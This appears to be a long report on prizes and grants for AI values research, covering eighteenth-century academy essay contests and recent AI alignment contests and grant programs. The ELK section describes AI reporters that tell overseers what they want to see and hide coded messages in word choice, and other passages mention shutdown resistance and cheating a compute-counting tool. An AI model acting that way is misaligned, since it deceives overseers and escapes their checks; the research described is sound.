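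The best defense of FROs is that a tool can speed up research even when nobody can specify the answers in advance. Over two decades, the cost of reading a million letters of DNA fell from more than $5,000 to less than a penny. Biologists then used sequencing in many ways its developers had not foreseen, such as identifying species from samples of air and water. Lean's developers do not have to know which theorems mathematicians will want to prove. Similarly, the builders of a moral dataset would not need to answer question B. A philosopher could use their data to find cases in which a popular principle has consequences its supporters reject, or in which rival principles recommend the same thing.

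This reply is convincing for fields held back by slow or expensive work. Philosophers spend time searching for cases and checking whether conclusions follow, and tools could help with both. Lean could check some moral arguments if somebody wrote out the premises precisely enough. But a valid argument from the premise that the majority should decide would pass the check, and so would one from the premise that it should not. The opponents would then know which premise they disagreed about, but they would still have to argue about it.

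A funder can find out cheaply whether philosophers would use such tools. Marblestone and Gamick want to start more projects with just enough money to meet the first difficulties. Convergent says about $60,000 pays for a workshop and a paper on possible FROs, and $1 million or more can support a team while it tests its plan. For question B, the team could give a prototype to 20 philosophers who disagree with one another and, six months later, ask them for any cases or objections they had used it to find. If their opponents already knew all of these cases and objections, the funder could stop before spending $20 million.

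## Academy prizes for moral and philosophical questions, 1750 to 1840

European learned academies offered prizes for essays on moral and philosophical questions for well over a century. These contests had no milestones, and no test could show that an answer was right. They are therefore useful evidence on what a prize might achieve for question B, about whose values an assistant should follow when its users disagree.

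### How a contest worked

The Académie française introduced its essay contests in 1670. Lifschitz and Urmann (2026), in *Writing to win the prize*, describe the rules that most later academies shared. Members of the academy chose a question and advertised it with a deadline, usually a year or two away. Anyone except the academy's permanent members could enter. Entrants left their names off their essays and wrote a motto at the top, usually a line from a classical author. With the essay, each sent an envelope containing the same motto and their name. After choosing a winner, the jury opened only the winner's envelope and usually burned the others. The winner received cash or a valuable medal, and the academy published the essay, sometimes with other entries it liked.

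The Berlin academy began annual contests in 1744 for a medal worth 50 ducats. According to Kant in the Classroom's *Academy of Sciences Essay Contests*, the academy's four departments took turns setting the question, and each judged the entries on its own question.

*The Enlightenment in Practice* (Caradonna, 2012) uses archives in Paris and the provinces to show that thousands of people entered the French contests, including some artisans and peasants. Lifschitz and Urmann put the number at more than 12,000 between 1670 and 1794, or about a hundred a year. The subjects included slavery, poverty and the education of women. The French monarchy also sponsored contests on practical matters such as drinking water and street lighting, and used the entries to find experts it could consult later. A sponsor can find experts this way even if the jury picks the wrong winner, as long as somebody reads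 the other entries.

Anonymity helped people whom the academies would not have admitted as members. Women won several French prizes, and the Jewish philosopher Moses Mendelssohn won a prize from the Berlin academy, although the Prussian king vetoed his membership.

### Rousseau at Dijon

In 1749 Jean-Jacques Rousseau was an obscure writer in his thirties who had tried poetry, theater and music. While out walking, he read in a magazine that the Dijon academy was offering its 1750 prize for an essay on whether the restoration of the sciences and arts had helped purify morals. He recalls in *Les Confessions de J. J. Rousseau* that he saw another universe at that moment and became another man. His essay argued that progress in the arts and sciences destroys virtue, and it beat thirteen rivals.

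In a review of Jeremy L. Caradonna's *The Enlightenment in Practice*, Vardi (2013) writes that the judges did not agree with Rousseau but admired his eloquence. Eloquence was the academy's official standard for its morals prize, and George Widdicombe, in the University of Oxford's *Writing for the Academy*, shows how closely Rousseau wrote to it. Rousseau arranged the essay as the Roman teacher Quintilian advised, flattered his readers, used many ancient examples and included an imaginary speech by the Roman statesman Fabricius. In the contest model with insight and polish, this academy put nearly all the weight on polish. It still got an essay that people read today, though Rousseau later called it "mediocre at best" in *A Discourse on the Sciences and the Arts*.

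The Dijon jury's choice of Rousseau was less daring than the story suggests. In *Études sur le Contrat social de Jean-Jacques Rousseau* (1964), Marcel Bouchard, then president of the Dijon academy, points out that two of the thirteen rivals argued the same side as Rousseau, and that this side was popular in the provinces and among the clergy. Bouchard also thinks magazine publicity and the public quarrel over the essay did more for its fame than the jury's report. During the quarrel, a Rouen surgeon named Le Cat published *Réfutation du discours qui remporte le prix a l'Académie de Dijon* (1751), posing as a Dijon judge who had voted against Rousseau. The academy disowned the pamphlet in 1752, praising Rousseau's courage and its own good faith in crowning him, and accepting that the public could overrule its decisions.

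For its 1754 prize, the Dijon academy asked where inequality among people comes from and whether natural law authorizes it. Rousseau entered again, with an essay that traced inequality to the rise of agriculture, property and government. The academy rejected it and gave the prize to the abbé Talbert. Tisserand (1936), in *Les concurrents de J.-J. Rousseau à l'Académie de Dijon*, published ten of the rival essays, including Talbert's. Rousseau's essay, unlike Talbert's, became a classic of political thought.

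Bouchard says the jury objected to the essay's length, not to its ideas or violent language. His account is not strong evidence, because he told the story as an excuse for ending his own speech and had his academy's reputation to think of. If he is right, the academy passed over the most important entry it ever received because it was too long. A modern sponsor who sets a word limit could do the same.

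### Mendelssohn and Kant in Berlin

For its 1763 prize, the Berlin academy asked whether the truths of metaphysics, and the first principles of morality in particular, can be proved as clearly as those of geometry. If not, entrants had to explain how certain such truths can be and whether that is enough to convince people completely. This is close to asking how verifiable an answer to a moral question can be.

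Mendelssohn won the prize. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moses Mendelssohn*, he argued that metaphysics uses the same method as mathematics, the analysis of concepts. Immanuel Kant, who came second, argued that the methods differ because mathematicians can start from definitions they make themselves, while philosophers have to work towards definitions of concepts that people already use. According to a letter from Kant in *1763*, translated by Zweig (2010), a merchant had delivered his entry and he learned of his second place from a Berlin newspaper. The academy published both essays in 1764, and scholars have since studied Kant's closely because it anticipates parts of his later philosophy.

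Basso remarks in *Über die Deutlichkeit* that by honoring both men the academy had not really answered its question. That is a fair complaint if a prize is meant to settle a dispute, but readers who could compare the two essays were probably better off than with only one.

Other Berlin contests suggest that the result depended partly on who was judging. For years the academy was divided over the philosophy of Leibniz and his follower Christian Wolff. In 1747 it gave the prize to an attack on Leibniz's theory that the world consists of simple substances called monads. The mathematician Leonhard Euler, a leading opponent of the theory, later admitted that one of its defenders should have shared the prize. In 1755 another attack on Leibniz won, and the academy faced bitter criticism, including from Mendelssohn, for rewarding an exceptionally mediocre essay. By 1763 a Wolffian headed the philosophy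 department, and Mendelssohn, who had defended Leibniz, won the prize. The pattern has at least one exception, since a Wolffian won in 1751 even though the academy clearly wanted a critique of Leibniz.

The Berlin contest most like question B asked whether it is useful to the people to be deceived. King Frederick II had pressed the academy to set it, and it drew 42 essays for the 1780 prize. The academy disqualified five for arriving late and four because their authors had revealed who they were. Kant in the Classroom gives the results for the rest:

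| | Deception is useful | Deception is not useful |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible essays | 13 | 20 |
| Essays the jury called good | 7 | 4 |
| Winners | 1 | 1 |

The jury approved 54% of the essays in favor of deception and 20% of those against. Perhaps the essays in favor were better, or perhaps the judges agreed with them. The difference could also be luck, since picking 11 of the 33 essays at random would produce a gap at least this large in favor of deception about 5% of the time.

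The academy split the prize between two essays, one on each side. A sponsor of question B could promise such a split in advance. Entrants would then have less reason to guess which answer the jury prefers, because they would compete only against people who had reached the same conclusion. The sponsor would get the best case for each position, but no verdict on which is right. It would also have to decide how many positions deserve a prize, which is harder when the question allows answers other than yes and no.

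### Schopenhauer in Norway and Denmark

Arthur Schopenhauer published his main work at 30 but was still almost unknown nearly twenty years later. In 1837 he saw a notice in a German journal that the Royal Norwegian Society of Sciences was offering a prize for an essay on whether self-consciousness can prove the freedom of the human will. Steinsholt recounts in *Arthur Schopenhauer Kan Menneskets frie Villie bevises af dets Selvbevidsthed?* that only three people entered. In January 1839 the society gave Schopenhauer its gold medal and made him a member.

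Schopenhauer argued that self-consciousness cannot prove that the will is free. People can observe that they are able to do what they want, but not that they could have wanted something else. Philosophers still read his essay, now under the title *On the Freedom of the Will*.

That July, Schopenhauer sent an essay to the Royal Danish Society of Sciences, which had asked about the foundation of morality. He criticized Kant's theory of duty at length and argued that morality rests on compassion. In January 1840 the society refused him the prize, although he was the only candidate, according to the translator's introduction to *The Basis of Morality*. The judges said he had misunderstood the question, and they objected to his rude remarks about eminent recent philosophers. Schopenhauer was furious and published the essay himself that September, stating on the title page that the Danish society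 had not approved it. This essay too is still read.

The Berlin academy had handled the same situation better. When it asked what progress metaphysics had made in Germany, it received only one entry, from Johann Christoph Schwab, by the 1792 deadline. It extended the deadline to 1795 and received more than thirty essays. Schwab still won half the money, and two others shared the rest. An extension is somewhat unfair to whoever met the original deadline, but it lets a sponsor seek better essays without rejecting the only one it has.

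When a jury says an author misunderstood the question, it is hard for outsiders to tell whether the author missed the point or saw that the question rests on a mistake. Rousseau and Schopenhauer both won prizes by answering no, so juries could accept an unwelcome answer to the question they had set. The Danish case suggests that they found it harder to reward an author who changed the question. This could easily happen with question B, because a good essay might argue that an assistant shouldn't follow anybody's values in particular. A sponsor who would welcome such an essay should say so in the rules.

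### Typical entries

Rousseau, Kant and Schopenhauer are a biased sample of the people who entered academy contests. Historians remember Kant's second place because of the books he wrote later, not because they searched the archives for good essays that lost. Kant in the Classroom counts 45 questions in the main series of Berlin contests, 38 of which produced a winner. At about a dozen entries per question, the series drew more than 500 essays, and only a handful are still famous. Ten of the winning authors were Lutheran pastors.

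The selection also makes it impossible to know how often juries were wrong. Academies published the winners and usually burned the names of the losers, so a prize helped to create the reputation by which later readers judge the jury's choice. An excellent losing essay by an unknown author could easily have disappeared. Even for the best-known contest, historians have barely analyzed the essays of Rousseau's thirteen rivals, according to *Der prix de morale der Akademie von Dijon für das Jahr 1750*. Vardi notes that Caradonna's book examines the content of only a few chosen entries.

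Urmann's Café Lumières essay *What Can We Know?* describes typical prize competitors as junior clergy, lawyers, physicians and university teachers, most of average intellectual background. Vardi likewise places nearly all of them in the professional middle classes. Anyone could enter, but a serious essay required classical examples and rhetorical conventions that people usually learned through an expensive education.

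Lifschitz and Urmann warn against reading the essays as sincere opinions. Most entrants wrote what they thought the jury wanted, and tried to work out why the academy had chosen its question. They aimed to be original enough to stand out while remaining respectably orthodox. The French authorities narrowed the debate further by vetting questions in advance.

Setting a question could produce good work even when the jury did not reward it. Kant wrote answers to four Berlin questions but probably submitted only one. Rousseau's essay on inequality and Schopenhauer's on morality were both contest entries that won no prize but are still read. All three might have written something similar anyway, but the contests gave them a subject and a deadline. The contests also brought Rousseau and Schopenhauer readers they had not found on their own.

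### Why the contests declined

Caradonna links the decline of the French contests to the Revolution, when even moderate public criticism became dangerous. The revolutionary parliament abolished them in 1793. Because the contests ended for political reasons, their end is not evidence that the academies or the public had lost faith in the juries.

Contests continued elsewhere, but interest in them was very uneven. From 1805, the Berlin academy used a new endowment to increase its prize for speculative philosophy. Nobody submitted an essay for its 1811 question on the relation between imagination and feeling.

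## Contests on AI alignment and AI values

Essay contests on AI work much like the academies' contests, but many organizers also publish their judging criteria, their comments on the winners and sometimes what they regret about the contest. Most have been about the alignment problem, and a few have come closer to values research.

### The AI Alignment Prize

The first series had four rounds between November 2017 and December 2018. Under the rules in *Announcing the AI Alignment Prize* (2017), entrants had to publish new ideas about alignment online, and the researcher Paul Christiano had the final say on the winners.

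According to *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*, the prize's four rounds drew 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries. The organizers paid out $15,000 in the first round and $20,000 in the last, so the average payout per entry rose from $375 to $2,000. That increase should have kept participation up if people had entered only for the money. *Announcement* says that Mowshowitz and Slepnev ended the prize because participation kept falling.

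In the comments on that announcement, readers debated the reasons. Some had stopped entering because the winners were mostly established people who would have done the work anyway. One winner, who had been studying molecule design, had worked on the winning idea for 5 to 10 hours a week, but partly for a job application and a course project. Another commenter said that without the prize they would probably have written up their research agenda much later or not at all. One organizer concluded that small, steady payments to beginners were more useful than money for the best work.

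### A diamond, a camera and a list of counterexamples

In January and February 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit founded by Christiano and unrelated to ARC Prize, ran a larger contest on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). ELK means getting an AI model to report what it knows.

*Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* explains the problem with a story about an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its owners watch through a camera, but a robber might tamper with the camera so that the diamond still appears to be there. Suppose a model called the predictor can forecast both the theft and the tampering. The owners train a second model, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", but they can reward only the answers they can check.

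Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. One, the "direct translator", answers from the information inside the predictor. The other, the "human simulator", gives the answer that a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the video misleads the person, which is when the owners need the truth. Entrants had to propose a training method that would produce the direct translator.

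The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* promised at least $5,000 for any proposal that survived all the counterexamples the organizers had already listed. A counterexample described a way the world could be in which the proposed training would produce a dishonest reporter. Nobody knew what a full solution would look like, so the judges tested each proposal by looking for counterexamples. A proposal could win even if it was wrong, as long as the judges had to come up with a new counterexample to refute it. Ideas that were both new to the judges and especially promising could earn up to $50,000.

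The list of counterexamples could grow during the contest. If several people sent in similar ideas, the organizers could publish the idea with a counterexample, which later entrants also had to address. They also paid for new counterexamples and let people email an outline to find out whether it was likely to qualify.

### How the proposals failed

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes the main families of proposals and the counterexample that defeated each one. One popular idea started from two situations with identical video: in one the diamond is safe, and in the other a thief has taken it. The human simulator says the diamond is there both times, while the direct translator says yes in the first case and no in the second. Entrants therefore proposed rewarding reporters whose answers varied more. But a reporter could also vary its answers by using the predictor's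 internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the stories that fit the video. This counterexample was already on the list, so the best proposals of this kind earned only a $1,000 honorable mention.

Other entrants proposed rewarding answers that helped another AI system with a task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. A reporter could cheat by hiding a code in its choice of words. The judges thought this loophole was almost always available, so proposals that it could break also earned only an honorable mention. Some entrants closed the loophole by restricting the possible answers and checking them for consistency. The judges could break these versions only by assuming that the reporter could hide its code in facts nobody could check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. They considered this a substantial extra assumption, so they awarded these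 versions prizes.

A third idea was for trainers to penalize sudden changes in answers. In the example, a robber puts a screen showing a film of the diamond in front of the camera, and does it faster on each attempt. On the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames, so the camera doesn't record it going up. The direct translator's answers barely change between the ninth attempt and the tenth, but the human simulator's answer switches from "gone" to "safe". The judges replied that the predictor might describe the world in sentences, where inserting the word "not" is a tiny change that reverses the meaning. An honest translation would then change suddenly as well.

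The center received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions, for a total of $274,000. The average prize was about $7,800, and nobody won $50,000. The organizers had counterexamples to all the main families of proposals, which covered about 90% of the submissions, so the problem remained unsolved. They found several new tricks and perspectives, but most entrants explored approaches the center had already considered. That would be a poor return for a sponsor who wanted only new ideas, but the center also wanted more people to understand the problem well enough to work on it. The 197 proposals are better evidence that it succeeded at that.

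### How much the rule left to the judges

The counterexample rule let outsiders partly check the judging, because they could read the list and see whether a proposal dealt with it. But the judges still had to decide when a counterexample was new. One family of proposals had a counterexample that was technically different from a listed one but had the same structure, and the organizers admitted that it was unclear whether such proposals deserved a prize. The judges also had to decide how far-fetched a new assumption was. They reported many "fuzzy judgment calls" and slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and did not plan to correct their mistakes.

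Even so, a losing entrant could dispute a specific counterexample, which is much easier than rebutting a juror who calls an essay unoriginal. In a comment under *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a winner who had been on the forum for about a month said the award made them want to try harder, then tried to rebut the center's counterexample to one strategy.

Publishing ideas during a contest also makes it harder to decide who deserves the money. The Alignment Research Center retroactively gave a few people prizes for earlier proposals. In a comment on the center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, one recipient estimated that they would have been only half as likely to have their idea if they hadn't read somebody else's comment. The recipient therefore considered half the credit shared and suggested splitting that half equally, which would give the other person 25% of the prize. They believed that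 the center had done this.

### From counterexamples to a score

Four years later, the same center had turned part of its research into a problem that could be scored numerically. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) asks for programs that estimate the average output of a neural network with random weights. Entrants can study the weights or run the network on many inputs, within a fixed limit on computation. The program with the smallest average error wins. The center hopes such methods will eventually reveal whether a highly capable system would behave dangerously in rare situations that testers might never think to try. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), the prizes totaled more than $150,000.

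A footnote to the announcement describes the center's earlier prizes as "more pedagogical or less central to our agenda". The center's salaried researchers had spent years arriving at a question that a computer could score. One of them, Jacob Hilton, was a winner of the 2022 contest, and *Returning to ARC* names him as the center's vice president of research.

A score did not capture everything the Alignment Research Center wanted, so its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) offer a further $10,000 and $20,000, at the center's discretion, for the methods that most improve its understanding. The center is less interested in carefully tuned constants and AI-written code that nobody can decipher. *A technique census of Phase 1* concludes that "score prizes reward silence, contribution prizes reward publishing". It cites a participant who looked at 1,405 scored submissions and found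 864 that beat their own, nearly all without any public explanation.

The scoring also had loopholes. The center warned at the start that programs could cheat the tool that counted their computation. In the second phase, the organizers banned computation outside that tool and cut each team's daily limit from 50 submissions to 10, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). A sponsor of question A, on keeping moral advice consistent when somebody rewords a case, should expect to revise its rules in a similar way.

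### A proof that anyone can check

AI Alignment Awards, a contest that ended in 2023, set two problems. One was goal misgeneralization, in which an AI system learns a goal that fits its training but differs from what its designers wanted. The other was the shutdown problem, how to build a useful AI agent that neither resists being switched off nor tries to bring it about. The contest drew 118 entries. Seven won prizes of $5,000 to $16,000, and five received honorable mentions of $1,000.

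Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 for proving that two reasonable demands on an agent conflict. Suppose the agent earns points for its work and should not care whether somebody shuts it down. The first demand is that if two actions carry the same risk of shutdown, the agent should prefer the one with more expected points. The second is that if one action earns more points than another when shutdown happens, and also when it doesn't, the agent should prefer that action. Four actions with invented numbers show how the conflict arises:

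| Action | Chance of shutdown | Points if shut down | Points if not | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1 | 11 | 2.0 |
| B | 10% | 0 | 10 | 9.0 |
| C | 10% | 10 | 5 | 5.5 |
| D | 90% | 9 | 4 | 8.5 |

The second demand requires the agent to prefer A to B, because A earns more in both cases. The first requires it to prefer B to C, which carry the same risk. The second also requires it to prefer C to D, and the first requires it to prefer D to A. These preferences form a cycle, so no agent with coherent preferences can meet both demands.

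Any reader can check this argument, but its importance is more a matter of judgment because it depends on how much designers need the two demands. Nate Soares, one of the judges, expected the argument to help researchers sort proposals by which demand each one gives up. Elliott Thornley won the top award, $16,000, for combining more general theorems of this kind with a proposed solution. Thornley published a paper on the theorems in the journal *Philosophical Studies* in 2024.

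The judges also paid for work they did not expect to succeed. Thane Ruthenis won $11,000 for a mathematical account of how training shapes an AI system's goals. The judge John Wentworth did not find the proposal "particularly promising" but praised its unusually strong grasp of part of the problem. Ruthenis had also won a prize in the ELK contest, so the judges may have been right about Ruthenis's ability.

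### Paying for a change of mind

In its 2023 AI Worldviews Contest, Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, offered $225,000 for the six essays that did most to inform its judges' thinking on two questions (Open Philanthropy, 2023). The first was how likely artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all valuable work, was to arrive by 2043. The second was how likely AGI was to cause a catastrophe if it arrived by 2070. Changing a judge's beliefs about these questions counted for two-thirds of the assessment, and clarifying the concepts involved counted for one-third.

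An essay's score under this rule depends on what the judges already think. The panel's estimates for AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%, so a strong case for 25% would raise some judges' estimates, lower others, and not change any that were already at 25%. The rule would also reward equally persuasive essays equally, whether or not they were right. Open Philanthropy kept the judges anonymous so that entrants would not write for one person's beliefs, but it published these ranges and pointed to its staff's writings as a guide to the panel's views. Entrants could therefore still tailor their essays to the panel, much as the academies' entrants tried to guess what their juries wanted.

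The contest drew 135 entries. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, wrote that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning essays, and that another panel could reasonably have chosen different winners. Several winners argued that the risk was lower than the judges believed, including one who put the chance of a certain kind of AI deception below 1%. Some readers worried that the funder was losing interest in the risk, and the organizer replied that the winning essays had not changed the judges' views much. Either the essays did little of what the rule rewarded most, or their main value was in stating an opposing case clearly.

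Outside the contest, Open Philanthropy also gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament in which forecasters had debated existential risks. The institute had held the tournament in 2022, before the contest opened. Open Philanthropy called the results the best recent challenge to its views on AI. It paid more for this work, which it had found itself, than for any of the 135 essays in the contest, where the top prize was $50,000.

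### Selling shares in a possible prize

More than 95% of those essays won nothing. Manifund let authors insure themselves by selling a share of whatever they might win. Its example is an author with a 5% chance of each of the three prize levels, $50,000, $37,500 and $25,000. On average, this author can expect

0.05 × $50,000 + 0.05 × $37,500 + 0.05 × $25,000 = $5,625

Manifund suggested valuing such an entry at about $5,000 and selling 10–20% of it. An author who sold 20% at that price would receive a guaranteed $1,000 and give up winnings worth $1,125 on average, so the guarantee would cost them an average of $125. If they won first prize, they would keep $40,000 of it as well as the $1,000.

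Manifund offered $50 for 5% of any good-faith entry's winnings. If all 135 authors had accepted, it would have spent $6,750 and collected 5% of the purse, or $11,250. But the offer valued each entry at only $1,000, so authors with strong essays had more reason to refuse. An investor who buys without reading may end up with the weaker essays.

Insurance also weakens the incentive to work. In Tullock's contest model, if everyone sells a fifth of their possible prize, everyone puts in a fifth less effort. That may be worth accepting if the insurance brings in capable people who can't afford to work unpaid. Manifund also let authors look for buyers before writing anything, as long as they didn't accept money until they were confident they would submit. The investor then does part of a grantmaker's job, but is betting on what the jury will like and has no particular reason to care whether the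 essay is right.

### Automating wisdom and philosophy

In 2024 AI Impacts, a research group, hosted a contest on a subject much closer to values research. In *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, Cotton-Barratt asked how AI systems might come to do wise or philosophical thinking. He defined philosophy as roughly the search for answers by thinking, "without the ability to observe answers". The judges would consider an essay's importance, analysis, clarity and promise for further work.

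The contest attracted 90 entries. After judging them, the organizers changed the prizes, as described in AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*:

| | Announced | Paid |
|---|---|---|
| First prize | $10,000 | $7,000 |
| Second prize | $5,000 | $6,000 |
| Other main prizes | $2,000 for the best in each of four categories | $4,000 and $3,000 |
| Runners-up | 4 × $500 | 10 × $500 |

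The judges agreed more about which four essays were best than about their order, so the organizers divided $20,000 among the four according to the judges' average views. They dropped the category prizes because many essays fitted several categories. Both changes fit the finding from peer review studies that judges struggle most to rank the best work. The total stayed at $25,000 and the organizers tried not to break any promise that entrants might have relied on, but the winner received $3,000 less than the advertised first prize. The rules allowed judges to split prizes in a tie, but a sponsor who expects a close result could announce more equal prizes at the start.

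The judges disagreed widely in their published comments. Rudolf Laine won first prize for an essay arguing that much of wisdom consists of applying the results of past experience, including traditions, instead of working out each problem afresh. Bradford Saad, a philosopher, had nominated the essay for a top prize. Linh Chi Nguyen, a researcher, trusted its careful reasoning but found no big original idea in it. David Manley, another philosopher, objected that people can follow a tradition wisely or superstitiously, so reliance on past experience cannot be what makes them wise. He advised Laine's readers to balance the essay with Oscar Delaney's essay against making AIs "wise", which had won only $500.

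Second prize went to Ruthenis, the winner from the two earlier contests, for proposed definitions of wisdom and philosophy. Nguyen liked the entry's ambition but thought it made many claims without arguing for them. Saad suspected that philosophers who did not know the online community behind many of its ideas would overestimate its originality. Gabriel Recchia's proposal to build more datasets won $3,000. Nguyen found little novelty in it, while Saad wanted more such practical work and less grand theory. Nguyen very much enjoyed a runner-up's paper on AI reasoning but guessed that its idea would do more harm than good if it succeeded.

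Averaging the judges' views hides these disagreements, which are about what makes work valuable as well as whether it is correct. Publishing the judges' comments lets readers decide which judge to trust. The comments also improved the essays, because the organizers let winners revise before publication. Laine split a long essay into three parts, and Recchia added ideas and a link to a project that was building datasets. Chris Leong, who won $4,000 for essays on training wise AI advisors, went on to lead a related project at AI Safety Camp, a training program.

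### Contests in 2025 and 2026

The first Manifund Essay Prize, in spring 2026, was smaller and faster. Manifund offered $500 for the best essay on each of three topics: how to manage a surge of charitable money, how to build an AI safety community in San Francisco, and how to make forecasting useful for decisions. One organizer did most of the judging. In Manifund's *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting*, he named twelve winners, explaining that he had liked too many entries to choose only three. Only the three first-place winners received $500 each.

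The organizer gave one honorable mention to an entry he disagreed with, in which Marcus Abramovitch argued that funders should stop paying for forecasting. It drew by far the most discussion of any entry, including replies from the heads of two forecasting organizations. The organizer wrote that he would have considered it for a higher prize if it hadn't arrived well after the deadline. A sponsor can be this informal when little money is at stake and everyone knows whose taste decides the winners.

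Other recent prizes have dealt with the philosophy of AI. The Berggruen Institute awards $50,000 a year for an essay in English and the same amount for one in Chinese, and cites the Dijon academy's contest as an inspiration. The neuroscientist Anil Seth won the 2025 English prize for "The Mythology of Conscious AI" (Seth 2026, *2025 Berggruen Prize Essay Competition*). Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI has awarded the first Bernard Williams Essay Prize, named after a philosopher who stressed that people's values conflict and doubted that anybody could codify ethical life. In MIT's *Envisioning the Future of Computing Prize* (2026), 60 students competed for a top award of $10,000. None of these contests set question B, about whose values an assistant should follow when its users disagree.

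AI-written entries are now a practical problem for organizers. In the 2024 wisdom contest, only one of the 90 entries was obviously the work of a language model alone. Astera, which recently ran an essay competition about reforming science, decided not to count AI use for or against entrants. After the judging, it checked all the essays with detection software. The essays it had rejected early tended to show more AI use, but results for the finalists were mixed. If thousands of competent AI-written essays arrive, a jury may have too little time to read the best entries carefully.

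### Counterexamples for question B

A sponsor could adapt the ELK rule to question B. Entrants would submit a procedure for deciding what the assistant should advise, and the judges would keep a public list of cases in which earlier procedures had failed. Entrants would earn $5,000 if their procedure handled every case on the list and the judges had to think of a new case in which it failed.

Suppose an entrant proposes that the assistant should advise each user according to that user's own beliefs. A brother and sister then ask it about their father. The brother believes children owe their parents care at home, so the assistant helps him plan to move their father into the family house. The sister believes they have no such duty, so it helps her plan to sell the same house to pay for a nursing home. People who agree with either sibling can see that something has gone wrong. Another entrant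 might fix the procedure by requiring the assistant to consider everyone its advice affects, and the judges would have to find a different case in which it fails.

The rule worked for ELK because everybody agreed on what counted as failure. If a thief has taken the diamond and the reporter knows it but says the diamond is safe, the reporter has failed. In many cases under question B, people would disagree about what counts as failure. Under majority rule, an assistant might tell a woman to give up her job and care for her father because most people in her country think she should. Some judges would call that a counterexample, and others would call it good advice. If the jury listed the case, it would be taking a side and requiring every later entrant to take the same one.

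The sponsor could avoid this by listing a case only when people on both sides reject the advice. It might show each proposed case to 50 people who believe in a duty of care at home and 50 who don't, and require 80% of each group to call the advice unacceptable. The list would then expose procedures that are cruel, impractical or inconsistent by standards both groups share. But it would leave out the woman's case and most of the other cases that make question B difficult. Several incompatible procedures could pass, and the list wouldn't help anyone choose among them.

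Entrants could also avoid counterexamples by being vague, since nobody can show that a procedure fails if it says only "give wise advice". The Alignment Research Center asked for proposals precise enough to put into practice. For question B, the sponsor could have three people who had never seen a procedure apply it to 20 new cases, and reject it if their advice often differed. A one-page limit would stop entrants from adding an exception for every case on the list.

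There may be no procedure that handles the whole list. Entrants in the ELK contest could argue that some of the listed conditions were impossible or contradicted one another. A proof like Snyder's would be just as useful here because it would show people which of their demands cannot all be met, though they would still have to decide which one to give up.

The sponsor might get the best value by paying for the cases themselves, at perhaps $1,000 each. Philosophers are good at inventing them, as Manley's objection to Laine shows, and the two groups of readers could check each one in an afternoon. Companies could then test their assistants on these cases without waiting for anybody to settle question B.

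## Grant programs for alignment research, and a fund that ran grants and prizes together

The contests on AI alignment and AI values each paid out a few hundred thousand dollars at most. Grant programs in the same field distribute far larger sums, and they pay before anyone knows the results. The funder has to judge a plan, a person or a community instead of a finished essay.

### The Alignment Project

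The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists. The total had reached £27 million when the project announced its first 60 grants in February 2026. Some partners support researchers in their own countries. According to the research institute Amii (2026), for example, Canada's AI safety institute backed four Canadian researchers, including two Amii fellows.

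UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes how the institute chose among more than 800 applications from 42 countries. It assessed each one for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team capability, and shortlisted 101. The institute helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, then expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. About three in five of the shortlisted applications won a grant. Studies of peer review suggest that assessors can spot weak proposals but struggle to rank good ones, so rejecting about seven in eight applications at the first stage probably excluded some good projects.

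The winners include the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who will study how an AI system's behavior adapts to its users' preferences and what changes when its designers can make it forget. Two Stanford researchers, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, want to make the outcome of training easier to predict. UK AISI defines alignment research as work toward AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human control. This definition leaves open whose values an assistant should follow when its users disagree.

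The announcement describes two rounds of assessment before payment and none afterwards. But UK AISI planned another round of grants for 2026, so researchers who want more money have a reason to deliver, as in Maurer and Scotchmer's model.

OpenAI contributed $7.5 million, or about £5.6 million, although its rivals can use the results. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that AI companies should do the work that needs their models and computing power, while outsiders explore conceptual ideas that may not suit any company's plans. OpenAI has no influence over which projects get funding. A similar arrangement would probably make the public more willing to trust company-funded values research.

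Other companies give computing credits instead of cash. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its service for training AI models. The credits help someone working on question A, about keeping moral advice consistent when somebody rewords a case, but they don't cover a philosopher's living expenses.

### Regranting

Manifund gives budgets to individual experts, called regrantors, who decide where the money goes. According to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, 22 regrantors have made 331 grants worth $5.1 million, an average of about $15,000 each. Some are too small to justify the expense of a committee review, such as $600 to help somebody present a poster in Tokyo.

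Regrantors mostly base their grants on their judgment of the people involved. Neel Nanda invited Forethought, a group that studies how to manage the arrival of superintelligent AI, to apply, and then gave it $200,000. Ethan Perez added $100,000 because Forethought's earlier work had influenced his own research. Thomas Larsen gave $40,000 to a project on how AI systems might influence one another's decisions without communicating, after asking several people he trusted about the team.

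This is quick, but it favors people the regrantors already know. Forethought received $365,000 from five regrantors, about 18% of the program's spending between spring 2025 and summer 2026. Values research got little, and the closest grants included $10,000 for a project on virtue ethics and AI training and $30,000 for one on aligning advanced AI with the interests of nonhumans.

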